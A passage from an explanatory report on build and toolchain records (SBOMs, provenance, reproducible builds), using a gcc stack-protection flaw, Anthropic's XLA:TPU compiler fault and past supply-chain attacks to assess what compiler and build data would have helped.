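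An ordinary SBOM search would not have given them that list. NIST's *CVE-2023-4039* (2023), an entry in the US vulnerability database, lists gcc itself as the affected product. A scanner that matches SBOMs against this entry can find machines with gcc installed, but not the programs that gcc compiled.

Suppose the chat company has some servers with 64-bit Arm processors and wants to know which of its files it built with an affected version and option. With toolchain data, it can apply these rules to each file in order:

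```
processor is not 64-bit Arm          -> exclude
compiler is not gcc                  -> exclude
gcc package contains the fix         -> exclude
stack protection was off             -> exclude, report as unprotected
any value needed above is missing    -> unknown
otherwise                            -> check the source code
```

The inventory below is invented, except for the package release in which Fedora fixed the flaw. Roy (2023), in *CVE-2023-4039 gcc*, gives that release as 13.2.1-3.

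| File | Processor | Compiler | Stack protection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| request_router | 64-bit Arm | Fedora gcc 13.2.1-1 | On | Check the source code |
| tokenizer.so | 64-bit Arm | Fedora gcc 13.2.1-3 | On | Exclude |
| log_shipper | 64-bit Arm | Fedora gcc 13.2.1-1 | Off | Exclude, unprotected |
| audio_decoder.so | 64-bit Arm | Clang 16 | On | Exclude |
| attention_kernels.so | 64-bit Intel-type | Ubuntu gcc 13.2.0-23ubuntu4 | On | Exclude |
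| image_resizer.so | 64-bit Arm | "gcc 13.2.1" | On | Unknown |
| speech_codec.so | 64-bit Arm | Not recorded | Not recorded | Unknown |

The company has one file to check, four to exclude and two it cannot classify. An excluded file can still be unsafe. For example, the flaw can't weaken the stack protection in log_shipper because the engineers never turned it on, which is arguably worse than having weakened protection.

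The entry for image_resizer.so looks complete but leaves out Fedora's package release. Since "13.2.1" could refer to a compiler with or without the fix, the company has to find the rest of the version in an old log or recompile the file. The record for speech_codec.so, which came from a supplier, is blank, so the company has to ask the supplier. If the company's search program skipped incomplete records, as the LiteLLM scripts skip missing logs, it would report one file to check and omit the other two.

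The engineers still need to find out whether request_router has local variables whose size is set at run time. Toolchain data doesn't show this, but the source revision in the build record identifies the code to search. This check can quickly rule out large programs. LWN's *A GCC -fstack-protector vulnerability on arm64* (2023) reports that, according to kernel developer Kees Cook, the flaw should not affect the Linux kernel because it no longer uses variable-length arrays.

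Without toolchain data, the company would have only an SBOM with seven names and versions. A search for gcc would find nothing, and someone could wrongly conclude that no file was affected. The engineers could read the processor type from the files and exclude attention_kernels.so, leaving six to investigate. They could then look for gcc's version in each file's `.comment` section and for the signs of stack protection described earlier. This is manageable for six files but slow for thousands, and impossible for an old release if the company has deleted its copy, even though customers may still be running that release.

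Even the complete records could mislead the company if they describe only its own compilation. If the engineers linked in a library that somebody else had compiled with an older gcc, tokenizer.so could still contain functions with the flaw. The search has to cover the library's build record too.

### The XLA fault that affected Claude

In August and September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude language models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces part of the problem to XLA:TPU, the model compiler for Google's AI chips (TPUs).

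Claude uses BF16 to calculate the probability of each possible next token. TPUs work natively in FP32, so the compiler may convert some operations to that format to save time. The setting `xla_allow_excess_precision` permits this and is on by default. As a result, operations that should have identified the same token as most likely ran at different precisions and sometimes produced different results, which could remove the most likely token from the candidates. Anthropic noticed in December 2024 that this token was occasionally missing and added a workaround.

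In late August 2025, Anthropic's engineers rewrote the code that selects Claude's tokens. They believed they had fixed the cause of an earlier fault, so they removed the workaround for it. But the workaround had also been hiding a second fault. To save time, the code used an approximate method for finding the most likely tokens, and the compiled version sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

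Several things made the fault hard to trace:

- Two unrelated problems overlapped with it. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, and the other occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.
- The fault came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.
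- Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad token.
- Privacy controls limited the engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen problems.

The engineers eventually reduced the fault to a short program that gave correct results on an ordinary processor but not on a TPU, and sent it to the compiler's developers. Anthropic undid the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September. Its public status log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company identified an effect on Opus 3 only on 12 September. Anthropic could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there too, as a precaution.

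Recording the compiler's version would probably not have pointed to the cause. The fault was already in the compiler when a change to Anthropic's own code exposed it, so the version might have been the same before and after the complaints. A list of the active settings could have helped explain the first problem in December 2024, but only if it included defaults, as with Ollama's repetition penalty.

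More basically, Anthropic says its engineers had no clear way to connect the complaints with particular recent changes. A dated record of every change to the code, compiler and settings on each type of server would have given them a list of possible causes. Once they had found the fault, they could also have used the record to identify every model that ran the new code on TPUs. That might have led them to Opus 3 before 12 September, although the postmortem does not describe the records they already had.

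### The cases compared

| Case | What the compiler's name and version would have shown | More useful evidence | Who could have used it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| XcodeGhost | Nothing unusual | A signature check or digest covering all of Xcode | App developers, before building |
| SolarWinds | Nothing unusual | Digests of source files as the compiler read them, or an independent rebuild | SolarWinds, at each build |
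| xz Utils | Nothing unusual at first, later a way to narrow the search | A comparison of the release archive with the repository | Linux distributions, before packaging |
| Ultralytics | Nothing unusual | Signed build provenance | Investigators, during and after the attack |
| Trivy | Nothing about the scanner | The commit digest of every build step, including steps that other steps fetch | Projects that ran Trivy, before each run |
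| LiteLLM | Nothing unusual | A log of package versions installed by each build | LiteLLM's users, after the discovery |
| gcc's stack protection | Part of the answer | Toolchain data with the exact package release, processor and options | Anyone who had compiled for Arm, after the announcement |
| XLA | Probably no change | A dated record of changes to code and settings, including defaults | Anthropic, during its investigation |

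The right kind of evidence is easier to identify in hindsight. In 2015, few developers had a reason to check all of Xcode before each build. A company that collected everything in the table would be keeping far more than NIST suggests, and someone would still have to compare the evidence with a trustworthy reference. Apple's signature was available throughout the XcodeGhost attack, but it did not protect developers who skipped the check or ignored a warning.

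These eight cases can't show how often toolchain data helps, because people write detailed public accounts mainly of large or unusual incidents. A company that finds a compiler bug and quickly recompiles the affected programs has little reason to publish a report, so routine cases where good records helped are probably missing. Undiscovered malicious compilers are missing too. None of the accounts includes a measurement of how much time a record of the compiler saved, so the benefit in the gcc example is based on an invented inventory, not on anything a company observed.

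## How complete and accurate the records are in practice

Most records would not help trace a flawed compiler. SBOM generators often list different libraries for the same program, and they miss much of the compiled code inside Python packages. Studies that compare these tools don't test whether an SBOM names the right compiler. Only a minority of Python releases come with signed provenance. Experimental tools for AI systems record container images and framework versions, but their developers have tested them on very little software.

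### SBOM generators compared on the same software

Developers usually create an SBOM with a generator, which scans a project and lists the components it recognises. *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) compared GitHub's built-in generator with three others (Syft, Trivy and Microsoft's SBOM Tool) on 10,000 popular projects, 1,000 in each of ten programming languages. None of GitHub's SBOMs met an older US minimum of seven fields, because they lacked suppliers' names. The SBOMs usually gave versions for the libraries a project requests directly. They listed the further libraries that these depend on only when the direct ones had versions.

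Different SBOM generators can produce very different package lists for the same project. In *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran six generators on 3,287 GitHub projects in C/C++, Java and Python. On average, the generators' package lists agreed by only 7.84 to 12.77 percent, depending on the language. The researchers repeated the test a year later with newer versions of the tools and found the same basic problems. The new versions also often disagreed with the old ones. This supports CISA's rule that an SBOM must give the version of its generator, because without it a reader can't tell whether the software changed or only the tool did.

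Low agreement doesn't show which tool is right, so Reichmann, Krane and colleagues (2026) wrote small test programs whose components they knew in advance. In *Poking Around in the Dark*, they ran five generators on 45 tests in six languages, 225 runs in total.

| How the outside code got into the program | What the generators found |
|---|---|
| A package manager installed it | Usually the right component, often with extra entries |
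| The developer copied a source file | Nothing |
| The build linked a library into the program | The library in Java programs, with two of the tools, and otherwise nothing |
| The program called the system's C library | Nothing |

The CUDA runtime that nvcc links into attention_kernels.so belongs in the third row. The researchers used default settings, so a user who turns on the options for deeper analysis may get better results. However, some of these options run the project's own code, which is dangerous if the code is malicious.

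Generators do best with package managers because they mainly read the files that package managers write. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares three generators on JavaScript and Rust projects and found that they disagreed more when a project had no lock file, and that some SBOMs came out empty. Reichmann and colleagues found that one tool, cdxgen, warns users about a missing lock file and another, ORT, may stop with an error, but others produce an SBOM without components. A reader could take such an SBOM to mean that the program has no dependencies.

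SBOMs already in circulation have similar gaps. In *No Edges, No Verdict*, Zięba-Kozarzewski (2026) collected 78,612 SBOMs from public code and found that 52.9 percent omitted the field showing which component depends on which. Nearly half the files came from a single source, but 42.3 percent of the remaining files also omitted the field.

### Entries for compilers and interpreters

None of these studies scores generators on whether they record the compiler that built a program. Reichmann and colleagues come closest. Four of their five tools listed Rust itself as a component of at least some Rust programs. They counted this as a false positive because they define a component as external code that ships with the product or runs as part of it.

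SBOM generators treat interpreters and package builders just as unevenly. Syft can read the Python version from a configuration file in a project's virtual environment (a folder with its own set of packages). cdxgen excludes a list of Python tools, including pip and setuptools, which install and build packages. Reichmann and colleagues point out that a reader can't tell whether pip is missing from an SBOM because nobody used it or because the generator removed it.

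The final SBOM can also miss packages that a container build installs for compilation and then discards, as *Bomfather* (2025) explains. Developers often remove gcc this way to keep the image small. A scan of the finished image can't find gcc, so somebody has to record it during the build.

### Compiled code inside Python packages

Python packages matter most for AI software, and many of them contain compiled libraries. Pillow, a popular image-processing package, includes several. In *Unmasking Phantom Dependencies with Software Bill-of-Materials as Ecosystem-Neutral Metadata*, Larson (2025) scanned an installed copy of Pillow with OSV-Scanner and Syft, and neither tool found any of these libraries. One of them, libwebp, had earlier contained a flaw that attackers were exploiting and could reach through Pillow.

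Larson also examined the 5,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI and found that a tool named auditwheel had copied system libraries into 212 of them. The two most common, libgcc_s in 112 projects and libstdc++ in 64, are support libraries that come with gcc. Part of the gcc toolchain therefore ships inside many Python packages, where an ordinary scan may not detect it. The version of such a library is only a clue to which compiler was used, because a developer can combine one release of gcc with support libraries from another.

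*Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) examined the top 100,000 packages on PyPI. Only 1,878 bundled outside libraries, but these affect 28 percent of PyPI because so many other packages depend on them.

The researchers built a tool, PyXSieve, that identifies where a bundled library came from. Packaging tools change some of a library's metadata when they copy it, but not its machine code. PyXSieve calculates a digest of that code and looks it up in a database of libraries from past and present Linux distributions. A match identifies the exact distribution package. If there is no match, PyXSieve treats the library as compiled by the developers of the package that bundles it, and usually gets the version by calling a function in the library that reports it.

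This worked for 73.4 percent of the libraries, and for 94.9 percent of those from projects with at least one known vulnerability. On a test set of 217 libraries, every vulnerability PyXSieve reported was real, compared with at most 32.9 percent for each of four other tools. The other four estimate only the original project's version, so they falsely report vulnerabilities that a distribution has already patched.

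PyXSieve reconstructs information that the builders had and could have recorded. A match can also help identify the compiler if the distribution has kept its build record for that package. For libraries compiled by the package's developers, the version alone does not identify the compiler.

Outdated build images were one of the main causes of the vulnerable libraries. Many projects compile their Linux packages in the standard manylinux2014 image, which is based on the CentOS 7 distribution. CentOS 7 stopped receiving security fixes in June 2024, so a package built there later can include old, flawed libraries even if its own code is new. If each release recorded its build image, a developer could find these packages with a single search. This is the clearest measured case for keeping toolchain data, although it supports recording the image and its contents more than the compiler's name.

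Alexopoulos and colleagues suggest updating the image's packages before each build. They acknowledge that this makes the build harder to reproduce, because the contents change from day to day. Saving the list of installed packages after the update would reduce the problem.

### Adoption of SBOMs and signed provenance

*PEP 770* (Larson, 2025) specifies a standard place for an SBOM inside a Python package. In a test with Pillow, adding such a file let the scanner find the bundled libraries. Later in 2025, Larson reported in *PEP 770 was accepted in April, what's happened since?* that more than 300 projects on PyPI were shipping these files. The 1,878 packages in the other study are a fairer comparison for that figure than the roughly 740,000 projects on PyPI, because most of those have no compiled libraries to declare. The files can also be incomplete. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that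 auditwheel lists libraries copied from a distribution but omits those the developers compiled themselves, and a reader would most want to know the compiler for the omitted ones.

Signed provenance has spread further. According to PyPI's review of 2025, 17 percent of that year's uploads had an attestation. As in the Ultralytics case, these attestations identify the repository and workflow but not the compiler.

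Whether a model on a hub is signed depends on its publisher. NVIDIA began signing the models in its own catalogue in March 2025, using OpenSSF's format. Hugging Face lets developers sign changes to a model's repository but does not require it. Neither kind of signature shows which software produced the weights.

### How often rebuilding gives the same file

Reproducibility rates offer an indirect test of build records. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann rebuilt 709,816 packages from 2017 to 2023 versions of Nixpkgs, the package collection behind NixOS (*Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale? Yes*, 2025). More than 99 percent compiled again, and between 69 and 91 percent matched the original bit for bit, depending on the date of the collection. The share that matched generally rose over time. In Debian's regular tests, more than 90 percent of the packages in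 its testing branch have also been reproducible.

The researchers traced about 15 percent of the Nixpkgs failures to build dates in the output. They could not measure how many failures come from using the wrong compiler, because Nix fixes the exact version of every tool in advance. Debian's tests also use the same tools for both builds of each package. These high rates show what developers can achieve when they know the toolchain.

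*An Empirical Study on Reproducible Packaging in Open-Source Ecosystems* (Benedetti, Solarin and colleagues, 2025) tested 4,000 packages from each of six ecosystems, including PyPI. In some ecosystems every package was reproducible, while in others nearly every package had problems. After fairly simple changes to the configuration and build tools, reproducibility rates were very high in all six. Settings and tool behaviour therefore explain many of the failures, so a failure to reproduce a package doesn't necessarily mean that the original developers used an unknown compiler version.

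### Tools that generate records for AI systems

Several research groups have built tools for AI SBOMs that collect information in different ways. AIBoMGen (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) trains the model on its own locked-down platform and signs the record, so the model's developer can't easily falsify it. AIGen (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026) gathers data from MLflow, a program for tracking training runs, and from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, and uses a language model to write the descriptive fields. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) defines signed links between data, training code, weights and the deployed system. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline from Oxford for secure research environments that hold sensitive data,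 such as health records.

| Tool | Toolchain data it records | How its developers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| AIBoMGen | Container image, framework and training settings | Short TensorFlow training jobs on one computer |
| AIGen | Versions and settings from MLflow, framework labels | 124 fields from eight projects |
| TAIBOM | Digests of training and inference code, with links to their SBOMs | A comparison with other formats on four tasks, without measurements |
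| Oxford pipeline | Packages, container digest, GPU and number format | 25 files for the format check, 17 workflows for finding vulnerabilities |

None of the four describes a field for the compiler that built the framework. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026), a related paper from Oxford, adds the operating system and kernel version but describes no compiler field either. With AIBoMGen or the Oxford pipeline, a reader would have to look for the compiler's details in the recorded container image. TAIBOM relies on ordinary SBOMs for its software details, so it has the same gaps they do.

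Pepe and colleagues rated 91 percent of AIGen's fields as perfect or good, but this score doesn't account for what the tool left out. Data copied directly from MLflow scored highest, while the language model sometimes invented details in the descriptive fields. A language model's summary of a project's documentation is therefore a poor source for a compiler's version.

The Oxford results are the most informative about toolchain data. When Radanliev and colleagues used their records to recreate software environments at four sites, 98.7 percent matched. They attribute the mismatches to operating-system libraries that the build had downloaded but not recorded, so newer versions replaced them. In a separate test, three of four sites recreated the container bit for bit. Both tests compared software environments rather than trained weights, so they don't show that anyone could reproduce a model.

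### Why developers do not make or use the records

The available surveys cover SBOMs in general rather than toolchain data. Wang, Wu and colleagues cite a Linux Foundation survey in which 90 percent of 341 organisations were using SBOMs or planning to, so the figure may overstate actual use. Vandendriessche and colleagues report that only about half of the 138 practitioners surveyed in *BOMs Away!* (Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues, 2024) were familiar with SBOMs. Obstacles to their use included a lack of mature tools, the work of keeping a record up to date by hand and confusion over competing formats.

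Fourné, Wermke and colleagues (2023) interviewed 24 people involved in the Reproducible Builds project for *It's like Flossing Your Teeth* and found that progress depended heavily on motivated individuals and on cooperation from the projects whose code they packaged. Even after a distribution's engineers find the cause of a mismatch, they may have to persuade someone else to fix it.

Maintainers may also not realise that their packages need attention. After Alexopoulos and colleagues reported vulnerable libraries, one maintainer replied that packages need rebuilding more often, even when their Python code hasn't changed. By the time the researchers wrote their paper, maintainers had fixed 54 of the problems.

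### Cost and volume

AIBoMGen took about 0.4 seconds to produce a record, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. A record for a large model would take longer, because the platform has to calculate digests of much bigger files, but the time would still be tiny compared with weeks of training.

People's time costs more. In the Oxford tests, automation cut an analyst's work on each validation from 110 minutes to 41, but that is still a lot for a team that releases software every day. Storage costs also add up if a company keeps every log and build image. The company could keep the tool versions, digests and distinct sets of compiler options permanently and delete the full logs of test builds after a few months. For releases that customers still use, it should keep the image too, because it is the only way to answer questions that nobody thought of at the time.

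### Secrecy

Some companies fear that a published record would help attackers find products built with a flawed compiler or without stack protection. Secrecy gives limited protection to software that customers can download, because the finished file often reveals the compiler's version and some of the hardening options. Secrecy makes more sense for a private service, whose programs outsiders never see, and for settings that reveal how a company tunes its models.

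A company can share the full record only with particular customers or investigators. It can also publish a summary. SLSA's format for this is the verification summary attestation, in which a trusted checker states that a file passed a given policy without revealing all the evidence. The chat company could use one to show that it compiled a library with an approved compiler and stack protection.

A summary covers only the questions its author had in mind. If somebody discovers a new flaw in gcc next year, customers can't search last year's summaries for it. They have to ask the supplier, which must still have the full record and be willing to check it. A contract can set a deadline for the answer.

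### Records that nobody checks

Engineers are unlikely to read thousands of these records, but software can check them against simple rules. A release system could reject any build whose compiler digest is not on an approved list, or whose image uses a distribution that no longer receives security fixes. The second rule would have blocked new packages built in manylinux2014 after June 2024.

Automated checks can also make an incomplete record more dangerous. Zięba-Kozarzewski tested a rule that ignored a vulnerability if the SBOM showed no path from the program to the flawed component. In a small test with 18 SBOMs, the rule hid 5 of 14 instances of flaws that attackers were known to exploit, including Log4Shell. The paths were missing because the SBOMs were incomplete. When the rule treated a missing path as "unknown", all five reappeared.

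The Oxford validator found every badly formed file in its test set, but a format check can't catch a well-formed record that names the wrong compiler. To find out how often this error occurs, companies would need to rebuild a few releases from time to time or compare their records with independent build logs.

### NIST's low ranking

NIST's low ranking of the task is a good reason to secure the build machines first, but a weaker reason to skip records that a build platform can produce automatically. None of these studies measured how much harm such records prevent. A small team could start by recording the digest and package list of each build image, which would reveal outdated libraries like those Alexopoulos and colleagues found. The options used for each file take more work to collect, so the team could collect them first for programs that handle untrusted input, where a missing protection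 matters most.
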